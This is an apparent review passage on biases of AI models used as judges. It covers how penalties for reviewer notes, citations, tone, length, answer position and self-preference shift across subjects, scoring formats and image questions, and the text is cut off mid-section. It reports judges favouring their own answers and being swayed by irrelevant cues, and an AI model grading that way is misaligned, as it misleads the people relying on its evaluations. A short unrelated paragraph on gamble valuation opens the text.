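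*New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a later test of the method, in which 55% of participants gave a lower value to 90 boxes of $25 than to 10 boxes of $25. These participants' random choices produced most of the odd results with mirrors, while the other participants gave values much closer to the correct ones. This supports the view that confusion about the method explains much of the apparent carry-over, though it doesn't show that complexity has no effect on how people value real gambles.

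## Does a model judge keep its biases when the subject matter changes?

Most biases keep their direction when a model judge moves to a new subject, but their size can change by a factor of two to four. The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the subject but kept the response format fixed. They had seven model judges score single answers from 1 to 10 on questions from nine benchmarks (public sets of test questions), and they made the same seven kinds of change to the answers on every benchmark.

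### Changing an answer but not its content

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each benchmark, on subjects that ranged from school mathematics to medicine and social reasoning, and a pool of six models wrote the original answers. One question asks where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The answer reasons that moss and trees are typical of a forest and picks "forest". These are the unfavourable versions of that answer:

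- *Source*: the name of GPT-2, an old and weak model, appears in front of the answer.
- *Reviewers*: a note says that only 19% of previous reviewers rated the answer as high-quality.
- *Author*: a note says that a known extremist provided the answer.
- *Revision*: a note says that no human has reviewed this raw AI output.
- *Citations*: "citation needed" follows each claim, and a note says that no source supports them.
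- *Length*: the wording is shorter.
- *Tone*: the answer is angry, and the moss is "wretched".

Each change also has a favourable version, such as GPT-4's name, an invented reference or slightly longer wording. The notes about source, reviewers, author and revision do not alter the answer. For length and tone, a model rewrote the answer, so graduate students compared 250 pairs of each kind. Their average ratings were within 0.06 of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. Raters also saw no difference in quality when the change concerned reviewers, citations, authors or revision.

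Xu and colleagues conclude that the lower scores for the altered answers are a bias and not a sensible use of evidence. But the raters saw both versions of each answer and could tell that the content was the same, whereas the judge saw only one. Hsee's experiments suggest that people might also have reacted to the notes if they had seen only one version. The raters' check shows that the answers were equally good, but not that a person marking a single answer would ignore what other reviewers thought.

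### One judge, nine subjects

The results for each subject cover one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It gave the original answers an average score of 5.84. The table shows how many points it took off for each unfavourable change.

| Change | Smallest drop | Largest drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disapproved | 1.03 (medicine) | 2.46 (common sense) | 1.56 |
| Disliked author | 0.55 (school maths) | 2.03 (social bias) | 0.94 |
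| Missing citations | 0.32 (social reasoning) | 1.25 (medicine) | 0.79 |
| Shorter wording | 0.39 (school maths) | 0.82 (graduate science) | 0.60 |
| No human review | 0.31 (school maths) | 0.85 (graduate science) | 0.57 |
| Weak model's name | 0.18 (social reasoning) | 0.55 (common sense) | 0.38 |
| Negative tone | 0.04 (school maths) | 0.11 (truthfulness) | 0.07 |

All 63 combinations of change and subject lowered the average score, although differences of less than 0.15 points between subjects could be due to chance. Reviewers' disapproval had the largest effect on six of the nine benchmarks. Missing citations had a larger effect on medicine, and a disliked author had a larger effect on the two social benchmarks. A tester who had tried only school mathematics would have expected the author's identity to lower the score by about half a point, and would have underestimated its effect on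 questions about social bias by a point and a half.

Xu and colleagues suggest that citations matter most where answers depend on facts, and that majority opinion overrides the judge's reasoning more than its recall. The results only partly fit this explanation. School mathematics needs reasoning, yet majority disapproval lowered scores there by 1.21 points, one of the smaller drops. Missing citations lowered scores by 1.05 points on the social bias questions, which don't test specialist knowledge.

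Another possible explanation is that irrelevant features matter more when the judge can't check the answer, as in the invented example of padding. Llama-3.1-8B should find graduate-level science harder to check than school mathematics, and all seven drops were larger on graduate science, though the differences for tone and for the disliked author were too small to be reliable. But the drop from disapproval was largest on common sense and school science, which should be among the easier subjects to check, so the difficulty of checking explains at most part of the pattern. The judges may also have had little to check the answers against, because the prompts the team printed have a slot for the answer but none for the question.

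Favourable changes had smaller and less consistent effects. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised scores on every subject, by 0.41 to 1.15 points. An invented reference raised scores by 0.21 points on medicine but lowered them by 0.16 on social reasoning. Longer wording added 0.32 points on graduate science and only 0.04 on school mathematics, which is within the margin of error. Someone who tested only school mathematics would have concluded that this judge did not favour longer answers.

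Oddly, a note saying that most reviewers had approved of the answer also lowered scores on all nine subjects, by 0.46 points on average. The judge may give lower scores whenever there is a note about reviewers. If the two effects add up, the presence of a note lowers the score by (0.46 + 1.56)/2 = 1.01 points, and the reviewers' verdict raises or lowers it by 0.55. Xu and colleagues didn't test this directly with a neutral note.

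The other six judges also took off points for unfavourable changes, with averages ranging from 0.36 for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Without results by subject, it's unclear whether their biases are stronger and weaker in the same subjects.

### Predicting biased scores on unseen subjects

If the same internal process causes a bias on several subjects, a detector built from a judge's activations on some of those subjects should also work on the others. Xu and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that separate original answers from altered ones that had lost points. Their simple detector measures how far a new answer's activations lie along those directions at each layer, then predicts whether the judge will take off at least one point because of the alteration.

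They trained the detector on six benchmarks and held back graduate science, social reasoning and social bias. They measured its success by the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the probability that the detector gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen answer that lost points unfairly than to a randomly chosen answer that got a fair score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

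| Detector | New questions on familiar subjects | Unseen subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, using only the bias directions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Richer, using many other features too | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A language model that reads only the text | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The richer detector had reached 0.93 during development, so its score fell much more than the simple detector's when the subject changed. It had probably learned patterns that were useful only on its training subjects. When the team held back different sets of three benchmarks, the simple detector still scored between 0.80 and 0.83.

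This is good evidence that part of the internal signal is common to several subjects. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because the AUC depends only on how the detector ranks answers. The detector could do equally well on two subjects even if the judge deducted twice as many points on one of them. Some of the detector's success may also come from detecting whether an answer was altered at all, which can be predicted from the activations almost perfectly (AUC of 0.97).

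The team also steered the judge to check that the directions affect its scores. Adding the direction for reviewers' disapproval to the activations for unaltered answers moved scores by an average of 3.43 points. Directions for three other biases, added at the same layer and strength, moved scores by an average of 1.38 points, and random directions moved them by 0.31. Each direction is therefore partly specific to its own bias and does more than lower scores in general.

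However, the swap compares different biases rather than different subjects. A direct test of carry-over would find the direction for one bias on mathematics and use it to steer scores on medicine. Xu and colleagues pooled six subjects when they estimated each direction, so their steering results can't show whether a bias carries over between subjects. They also examined the activations of only three judges, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and built the detector for the smallest.

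### When a lenient judge turns strict

A judge can also be too generous or too strict with every model it marks. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models mark their own and one another's work on MT-Bench (80 general questions, marked from 1 to 10) and MindEval (50 simulated therapy sessions, marked from 1 to 5). The researchers measured leniency by comparing each judge's average mark with that of the whole panel.

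Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were strict on both. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, but Zhu and colleagues describe it as one of the harshest on MindEval, although its average mark there was slightly below the panel's average and made it the third strictest of the five. Leniency on one benchmark correlated at about 0.5 with leniency on the other, but five judges are far too few to trust that figure.

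Gemini's marks look more consistent when set beside the average of the other four judges:

| Model marked | MT-Bench: other judges | MT-Bench: Gemini | MindEval: other judges | MindEval: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.36 | 9.62 | 4.36 | 4.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.47 | 9.71 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.47 | 9.88 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.69 | 8.58 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
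| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.12 | 7.16 | 2.68 | 1.69 |
| Average | 8.02 | 8.99 | 3.66 | 3.45 |

On MindEval, Gemini was harsh only to the two weakest models. On both benchmarks, it exaggerated the differences between models. When the other judges' marks rose by one point, Gemini's rose by about 1.9 points on MT-Bench and 1.8 on MindEval. Its marks matched theirs at about 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 3.9 out of 5 on MindEval, roughly two thirds and three quarters of the way up the scales. Most of the work on MT-Bench scored above the matching point, so Gemini looked lenient there, while more of the work on MindEval scored below it.

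The same habit could therefore produce a generous average in one place and a strict one in another, much as Enke and Graeber's model gives opposite average errors when the mix of questions changes. But this pattern comes from five pairs of numbers, and besides its different subject, MindEval has a different scale, a more detailed marking scheme and much longer conversations.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that works without knowing how lenient a judge will be on a new subject. The tester gives the items to the judges in rotation, so each marks an equal share and their average differences cancel. In simulations on MT-Bench, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time. Rotation did so 20% of the time with the same number of judge calls. It can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

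### Close calls

Subjects also differ in how often a judge must choose between answers that seem almost equally good. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) studied this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, using eight "typed decision models", which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and seven ordinary model judges. All fifteen compared pairs of answers before and after changes such as swapping their order, adding a fake citation or claiming that most people preferred one answer.

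In most of the tests, the changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed model had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a reversal halved with each 0.1 increase in probability. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar result for Jev, one of these models. When the two answers swapped places, 46% of its least confident verdicts changed, compared with 3 of 1,293 confident ones.

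The same bias can reverse a close call more easily than a confident verdict, because losing 10 points of probability changes a verdict at 55% but not one at 95%. The share of close calls in a subject therefore affects how many verdicts change, as in the transport formula. With the rates above, 5.7% of verdicts would change in a subject where 10% are close calls and the rest are confident, and 16.5% would change in one where half are close calls.

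Adding an emotional tone or a citation to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. On mathematics and science questions, a typical typed model picked the better answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time after that answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. Part of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

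Tone hardly affected the scores in Xu and colleagues' study. Both studies used problems from the same set of school mathematics questions, so the subject can't explain the whole difference. The format, the rewrites and the judges all differed.

It remains unclear whether biases grow when nobody can verify the answer. Every question Lukassen and colleagues used had either a correct answer or a preferred one on record. They warn that their results may not apply to judgements such as whether an explanation would help a lay reader, where tone and style may count for more. They also ran each test on only one of two question sets, so they could not compare, for example, position bias on mathematics with position bias on role play.

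### Older and newer judges

The ordinary judges in the same study include two models from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, so the results show how biases on a fixed set of questions differ between generations. Lukassen and colleagues measured each bias as the percentage of verdicts that a change reversed, minus the percentage that changed when they resent the same prompt.

Position bias had almost disappeared in the 2026 judges. After allowing for chance, swapping the order of the answers reversed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% of any 2026 judge's. Length bias had changed direction. When the better answer was padded, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it more often (95% of the time, up from 86%), but the typical 2026 judge picked it less often (85%, down from 97%). GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured answers with citations, while the newer judges marked them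 down.

The newer judges aren't less biased in every respect. Averaged over all twelve tests and after correcting for chance, the typical 2026 judge reacted wrongly in 9.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for GPT-4o. The results for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be a poor guide to how a current judge behaves, even on the same nine subjects.

Judges tend to fail on the same items. When a 2026 judge's verdict changed, a typed model's verdict on the same prompt changed 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the judge's verdict did not change (averaging over both directions of the comparison). In a statistical model that separates prompt effects from judge effects, the prompt effects for the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. A cheap judge could therefore help a tester find the items in a new subject that are most likely to mislead a more expensive judge.

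### How well one subject predicts another

Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores for shorter wording, missing human review, a weak model's name and reviewers' disapproval on all nine subjects, and the size of each penalty was roughly the same across subjects. Each penalty's standard deviation between subjects was between a quarter and two fifths of its average. The average penalty for shorter wording was 0.60 points, so a tester could expect the penalty on a new subject of the same kind to be roughly within 0.16 points of that.

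The penalties for missing citations and disliked authors kept their direction across subjects, but their size varied, with standard deviations of about half the average for missing citations and three fifths for disliked authors. The largest penalties came where the note seemed most relevant to the question, so the subject gives some indication of a penalty's size. The reward for an invented reference and Gemini 3 Flash's leniency changed in both direction and size, so measuring either on one subject can't replace testing it on another.

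## Does a model judge keep its biases when the format changes?

Changing the format can make a bias several times larger or smaller, though part of the change may come from how the bias is measured rather than from the judge. Lukassen and colleagues used comparisons and the study of nine subjects used single scores, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of format. Other researchers have tested the same answers with both pairwise judging and single-answer scoring.

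### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The rewrite had to keep the answer's factual claims, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

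About 35% of verdicts flipped when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% did when it scored each answer from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for small and large judges.

A second test used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. Both answers followed every rule, so the right verdict was a tie. When scoring the answers, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed it.

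One possible explanation is that a judge pays more attention to tone when it can see a plainer answer alongside. Another is that tone affects the judge equally in both formats, but the scores are too coarse to show it. For example, if a judge would put a plain answer at 5.1 and an assertive one at 5.3, both get a 5 when scores are whole numbers, but the assertive answer wins every comparison.

Coarse scores can't fully explain the difference between the formats. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a good answer with one that broke some of the formatting rules, and made only the worse answer assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but the scores still ranked the good answer first about as often as before. If tone and a broken rule had the same relative weight in both formats, tone would have outweighed the broken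 rule in both or in neither.

Coarse measurement does seem to hide some biases, though. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge the quality of recorded speech. When they made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder one, by an average of 58% to 42%. One of the five, SQ-LLM, gave the two clips identical scores when it rated them separately, so a test of its scores alone would have missed the preference. The judges' written explanations also rarely mentioned the sound cue that had changed the verdict.

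A bias can still appear in single scores. Huo and colleagues found that the speaker's emotion affected the scores of four of the five judges they tested for this bias, although the direction of the effect varied.

Pairwise judging can also be the less biased format. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), judges favoured their own answers less when they chose between two answers on each of five qualities than when they scored each answer separately.

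Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that pairwise judging also makes judges agree more. Anand asked how reliably one judge could tell AI systems apart if it had unlimited questions to mark. The limit is:

reliability = σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_judge)

The first variance measures real differences between systems, and the second measures how far judges disagree about particular systems. Adding questions doesn't reduce that disagreement. With scores from 0 to 5, the limit was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions for a panel of current judges. It was lower for a panel that included weak and old judges. With pairwise choices, the limit was 0.99, but that figure comes from only 11 systems and four judges.

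This is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' results, because judges can agree with one another and still share a bias. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Judges may therefore disagree with one another less in pairwise judging but be influenced more by position and tone.

### Biases that need a scale or a list

To measure score range bias, Fujinuma had Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of news summaries that people had rated. The scale always had five points, but its lowest number varied from 0 to 3. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings, with and without a correction.

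| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, corrected | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With the new numbers, the models tended to give particular scores rather than moving every score up by a point, which would have left the correlations unchanged. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly gave a 4, whatever the quality of the summary.

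The correction, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family that favours the same numbers but is much worse at judging quality. For each possible score, it calculates

log p_judge − λ log p_small

and the judge gives the score with the highest result. Here p is the probability that each model assigns to the score, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose λ is 0.5, the judge gives a 4 a probability of 50% and a 3 a probability of 40%, and the small model gives them 64% and 16%. The correction amounts to dividing the judge's probability by the square root of the small model's, which gives 0.50/0.8 = 0.63 for a 4 and 0.40/0.4 = 1.0 for a 3. The judge therefore answers 3. In Fujinuma's tests, the correction helped most on the scale from 2 to 6 and slightly hurt the Llama judge on two others.

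Position bias can occur when a judge scores a single answer, not only when it compares two. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a judge choosing from a list of described scores is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. Across four datasets, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 25% to 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 23% to 28% of the time.

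These preferences can change results even though they look small. When judges scored several answers in a list, reordering the list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly unbiased in this format, including on news summaries, but it favoured the first summary in some direct comparisons run by another team.

### What a swap test measures

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, that team (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries. Four judges each compared every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Longer summaries had won 74% of comparisons at first, so the team kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length.

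A judge that picks the same slot in both orders has contradicted itself, because the swap puts a different summary in that slot. This happened in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

| Judge | Article position | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7% | 26% |
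| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Before | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After | 11% | 12% |

The total alone doesn't separate bias from noise. A judge that chose at random would pick the same slot twice in half of all pairs, split equally between the two slots. GPT-OSS-120B's 24% is split almost equally, so it looks more like noise than position bias. DeepSeek-V3.1's 53% is almost all for the first slot, which noise can't explain.

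In seven of the eight rows, judges favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes before them and the second when it comes after. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias is therefore better described as a preference for the summary next to the article than as a preference for the first summary, which reverses when the article moves. This description fits both layouts and is a better basis for predicting the model's verdicts in a third.

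All four judges date from 2024 or 2025. Position bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so newer judges might do better here too, although these summaries were unusually similar.

### When the judge may answer "equal"

Letting the judge call a tie can reduce contradictions without reducing the bias. Suppose two summaries differ in quality by 0 to 4 points, with every difference equally likely, and the judge adds 2 points to whichever comes first. If it sees each pair in both orders and must choose a winner each time, it contradicts itself by picking the first summary both times whenever the real difference is below 2 points, which is half of all pairs.

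Now suppose the judge is allowed to answer "equal" when its totals are within 1 point of each other. It picks the first slot in both orders only when the real difference is below 1 point, which happens in a quarter of pairs. When the difference is between 1 and 3 points, it picks the better summary if that comes first and answers "equal" if it comes second. The order affects the verdict in 75% of pairs instead of 50%, although the bonus for coming first is still 2 points.

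| Result after swapping the order | Must choose | May answer "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Same slot twice | 50% | 25% |
| "Equal" in one order only | – | 50% |
| Same summary twice | 50% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini followed this pattern when the article came first. The option to answer "equal" reduced its same-slot verdicts from 27% of pairs to 13%, but in another 26% it answered "equal" in one order and chose a summary in the other. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, same-slot verdicts fell in seven, but the share of pairs in which order mattered rose in six. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever answered "equal", but offering the option raised the share of pairs in which order mattered from 53% to 70% when the article came first.

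In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, judges picked the same position before and after the answers were swapped in 19% of comparisons, but the swap changed 35% of verdicts. A tester who counts only same-position picks can therefore miss much of the effect of answer order.

Zarei and colleagues had more success when they had the judge write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion, such as coherence or fluency, before giving a verdict, and allowed it to answer "equal". Together, these changes reduced the share of verdicts that depended on order by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without them. However, across both orders, the judges answered "equal" each time in 51% to 67% of cases and picked the same winner in only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would pass a swap test perfectly but be useless for choosing between summaries. The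 team collected no human ratings, so the study can't show how many of these ties were correct.

### Judges that see images

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested whether the familiar biases recur when questions include an image, by having five judges compare answers to 200 such questions. Some judges changed their preference when the answers swapped places, and the judges were even more likely to prefer an answer padded with filler sentences. When scoring single answers, judges also tended to give their own answers higher scores. This is evidence that, on average, the biases carry over from text to images. The study can't show whether images make the biases stronger, because the judges didn't compare matching answers to questions without images.

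In the main experiment, 26 judges gave single scores from 1 to 10. Some of the tests make sense only with images. In one, Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle. A good judge should have lowered its score sharply, because it could no longer check the answer. On average, scores fell by only 29% of the largest possible drop, with a range from 5% for GPT-4.1 mini to 91% for Gemini-3-Pro. Judges were much better at noticing a mismatch between question and answer, lowering their scores by 98% of the largest possible drop when the researchers substituted an unrelated question.

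Another test added an unrelated image to a text-only question and answer without changing the text. Scores changed by an average of about 10% of the largest possible change. Some of that is noise, because most judges' scores also vary when the same prompt is repeated. But LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores, which did not vary between runs, still changed by about 5% with an unrelated image and 3% with a blank one.

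A forced score may also make a judge look worse than it is. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5 mini answer "N/A", it did so for 87% of answers when both the question and the image were missing, but only 9% when just the image was missing. They excluded the "N/A" answers from the results, and in the remaining cases with both missing, the judge's average drop in score shrank from 34% of the maximum to 15%. By that measure the judge had become less sensitive to missing evidence, although it had correctly declined to score most of those answers.

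### Measuring social bias with different tasks

A new format can also change what a question is about. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, built three tasks from the same 29 propositions about gender, region and occupation. Depending on the task, five models estimated how widely people hold a view, made decisions such as hiring or credit, or rated an association between a group and a trait. They answered on a five-point scale in every task.

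The effect of the group's identity was 0.80 in the first task, about −0.05 in the decisions and 0.28 in the association ratings. Someone who used only one task could therefore conclude that the models had a large bias, none or a moderate one.

Zhou asked people whether the tasks still expressed the same propositions. Everyone agreed that the first and third did. But in 38 of 58 comparisons between the first task and the decisions, most of the four trained raters said the propositions differed, partly because a hiring decision also involves qualifications and the demands of the job. The drop from 0.80 to −0.05 therefore reflects a change in content as well as a change of task, and doesn't show that the models become fairer when they make decisions.

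Even the two well-matched tasks may measure different things. A model that correctly reports that many people hold a prejudice will show a large effect in the first task, whether or not it makes the same association itself. The difference between 0.80 and 0.28 could come from what the tasks measure, a real change in bias, or both.

The propositions with the largest effects in one task also didn't reliably have the largest effects in another. All correlations between tasks were between -0.28 and 0.28. But Zhou doesn't report how reliable these scores were, so noise may have weakened the correlations.

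## Does a model favour its own work on every kind of task?

Model judges often favour their own work, but a judge may do so strongly on one kind of task and hardly at all on another. Self-preference is also harder to measure than length or position bias. A tester can pad an answer or move it to second place without changing its content, but she can't turn another model's answer into the judge's own. She has to compare different answers, and the judge may prefer its own because it is better.

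### When the judge's own answers are better

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models answer 500 general requests. Each model then compared its own answers with its rival's. A panel of three other models voted on the same pairs, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct verdict. They measured self-preference as the share of wins a model gave itself minus the share the panel gave it. In the table, the rival is always Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

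| Judge | Wins it gives itself | Wins the panel gives it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B picks itself most often, but the panel almost entirely agrees with it. Qwen2.5-32B gives itself 12.8 points more than an even split. The panel's view of quality accounts for 10.2 of those points, leaving 2.6 as possible self-preference. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the questions, chance alone gives these differences a standard error of about 2 points, so only the result for R1-Distill stands out. The panel can also be wrong; in a separate check on 100 pairs, it agreed with human raters 74% of the time.

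The same bias can look large or small depending on the rival. Chen and colleagues write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer really is, and b is the judge's self-preference. If b is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge's win rate rises from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answers are much better (δ = 2.5), the same b raises it only from 92% to 95%. On this scale, QwQ-32B's bias is about 0.09 and Qwen2.5-32B's about 0.11, assuming the quality gap is the same on every question. These are nearly equal, although the table shows differences of 0.6 and 2.6 points. A tester who compares self-preference on essays and proofs therefore needs to know how evenly matched the models are on each.

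A poor judge can also look biased on this measure. A judge that picked at random would give itself half the wins, so if its answers deserved to win only 10% of the time, it would appear to favour itself by 40 points. Chen and colleagues found a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but poor judging could explain much of the gap. In *Are LLM evaluators really narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better.

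### Correcting for quality and strictness

A judge that gives its own answers higher scores than people do may simply be lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, correct for both quality and leniency with a regression. Leaving out a term for the criterion being scored, it is:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

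The constant *a* is each judge's leniency. The slope β measures how closely the judge follows human scores, γ is self-preference, and λ is preference for other models from the same developer's family. Suppose a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the answer from another developer's model and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and people and the models scored the answers on six criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Self-preference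 was typically about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as was the gap between the best two models.

Noise in the human scores could create some of this. It makes β too small, so the regression underestimates how much of a better model's advantage comes from quality. Suppose a judge's answers are really 0.1 better than its rivals' and the true β is 0.8, but noise halves the estimate to 0.4. The regression then attributes 0.04 of the judge's justified 0.08 advantage to quality and the other 0.04 to self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues obtained similar results when models from other families replaced the human raters, but those models' scores contain noise too.

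### The same judges on two subjects

A rough version of this correction also works on Zhu and colleagues' marks for general questions (MT-Bench, out of 10) and therapy sessions (MindEval, out of 5). For each judge, one can fit a line relating its marks for the other four models to the other judges' average marks for the same models. The line predicts the mark the judge would give its own work if it marked that work the way it marks the other models' work.

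| Judge | MT-Bench: predicted | MT-Bench: given | MindEval: predicted | MindEval: given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.88 | 8.67 | 3.62 | 3.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.35 | 8.52 | 3.72 | 4.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.81 | 9.88 | 3.74 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.65 | 8.71 | 4.04 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.78 | 8.02 | 3.69 | 3.26 |

Judges rated themselves higher than predicted in nine of the ten cases, which suggests that self-preference carries over on average. But the judge with the largest excess was GPT-5.2 on general questions and Claude on therapy sessions, and each was close to its prediction on the other subject. A tester who chose the judge with the least self-preference on one subject could easily pick one with strong self-preference on the other. Each line is based on only four points, so the small differences mean little.

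The correction matters most for Qwen. Qwen scored itself 0.89 and 0.78 points above the panel's average on the two benchmarks, a larger increase than it gave any other model. On MT-Bench, its marks put it in a tie for first place, although the panel ranked it last. But it gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 there, so any weak model would have gained from its marks. On MindEval, it ranked itself last and gave itself a lower mark than the line predicts.

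### Open-ended and checkable tasks

Most of the models that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested as judges favoured their own work more on open-ended questions than on summaries. The kind of task may not be the cause, because the summarisation prompts came from older collections and the judges may have seen human verdicts on them in training.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* tested 20 models on 100 general requests and compared only answers that two stronger models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. It counted how often a judge picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted how often the judge picked a given rival's answer over another rival's. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Eight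 models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured their rivals and three did neither. Even among the 13 models that usually recognised a much better answer, six favoured themselves by at least 8 percentage points.

Subtracting the baseline removes less than it is meant to. The baseline counts every pair of rival answers both ways round, so it can't exceed 50%, however strong the judge's taste. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points would therefore appear to favour itself, even if it liked them just as much in a rival's answer. The study also compared three kinds of request, but its two sets of results conflict. For text generation, Gemma-3-27B's bias is −0.12 in one set and +0.117 in the other.

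On mathematics, factual questions and code, a tester can check whether the answer a judge prefers is correct. *Do LLM evaluators prefer themselves for a reason?* (2025) found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers here was justified, because those answers were more often correct. The models still sometimes favoured their own wrong answers over correct ones. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to favour the ones they did give. Models favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

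Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-preference bias in rubric-based evaluation of large language models*, found that judges favoured models from their own family even when marking answers against a rubric. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, all 12 models favoured their own image captions, even after a correction for caption quality and how high each judge generally scores. The correction rescales every model's results to the same spread, so the results show which models a judge favours but not by how many points.

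In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, using one description written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose the option with the machine-written description more often than people did. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models also preferred their own output to better human work.

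### What might cause self-preference

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each makes a different prediction about new tasks:

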